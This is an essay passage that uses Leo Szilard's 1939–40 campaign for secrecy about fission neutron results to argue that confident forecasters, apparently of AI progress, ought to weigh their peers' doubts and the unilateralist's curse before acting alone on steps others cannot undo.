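Szilard could pay for an experiment, but to keep the finding secret he needed every laboratory that might find the neutrons to stay quiet. Most of the physicists in them thought a bomb was unlikely or far off.

A peer who doubts the forecast date also doubts the emergency, so confident forecasters, who often say there is no time to convince everyone, are asking that peer to accept the disputed point first. Forecasters can spend their own savings on the forecast, but a colleague who would give up a publication or a career for it is entitled to decide based on their own estimate.

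A confident forecaster has a further reason for caution when any one person can act for everybody. Suppose five equally well-informed laboratories each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe to publish something dangerous. If they err independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 41%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, discuss how people in this situation should allow for the chance that they are wrong. Even without talking to the others, each person can reason that if their decision makes the difference, the others have probably held back, perhaps for good reason. A confident forecaster who finds that nobody else in such a group wants to act should take that as a warning.

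A rule like this applies to steps that other people would have to live with and couldn't undo, so it needn't have stopped Szilard from arguing, running his experiment or withholding his own results.

Fermi behaved well in the argument over secrecy. He wanted to publish the neutron results, but when Szilard and another physicist, Edward Teller, disagreed, he said this was a democracy and accepted the majority's view. Then Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris published its own neutron results. Fermi saw no point in waiting longer, so he and Szilard left the decision to George Pegram, the head of their department. After some weeks Pegram decided to publish, partly because Rabi wrongly believed the results had already leaked to Illinois.

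Szilard had approached the French badly. He wrote to Joliot in February and said that a cable might follow, but none came for weeks. Fermi wrote two days after Szilard and didn't mention secrecy. When a proper proposal arrived at the end of March, it allowed scientists to send papers to journals at once to secure credit, while delaying publication. Two leading British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, promised to support it, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts. Joliot's team refused. They had read a mistaken news report that Americans had already published the discovery, they feared losing credit and funding, and as far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group wanted secrecy. Weart thinks they might have taken the proposal more seriously if it had come from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American.

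The French soon published an estimate of how many neutrons each split atom releases, which prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments. So waiting for agreement can do harm, and the group's decision can be wrong. Agreeing beforehand on what would justify acting can reduce the delay. The claimant and the peer might decide in January to start preparing if AI completes a named job by June, while they still disagree about whether it will.

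The physicists did manage to keep secrets in 1940. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send papers on uranium to a committee. It would hold back the sensitive ones and record their dates so that the researchers could claim credit later. Fermi had lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, but he kept it secret when Pegram asked. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and gave up on carbon, which could have made a reactor work. Breit's terms helped win support for secrecy, but so did the German advance through France. Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, wrote to Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.
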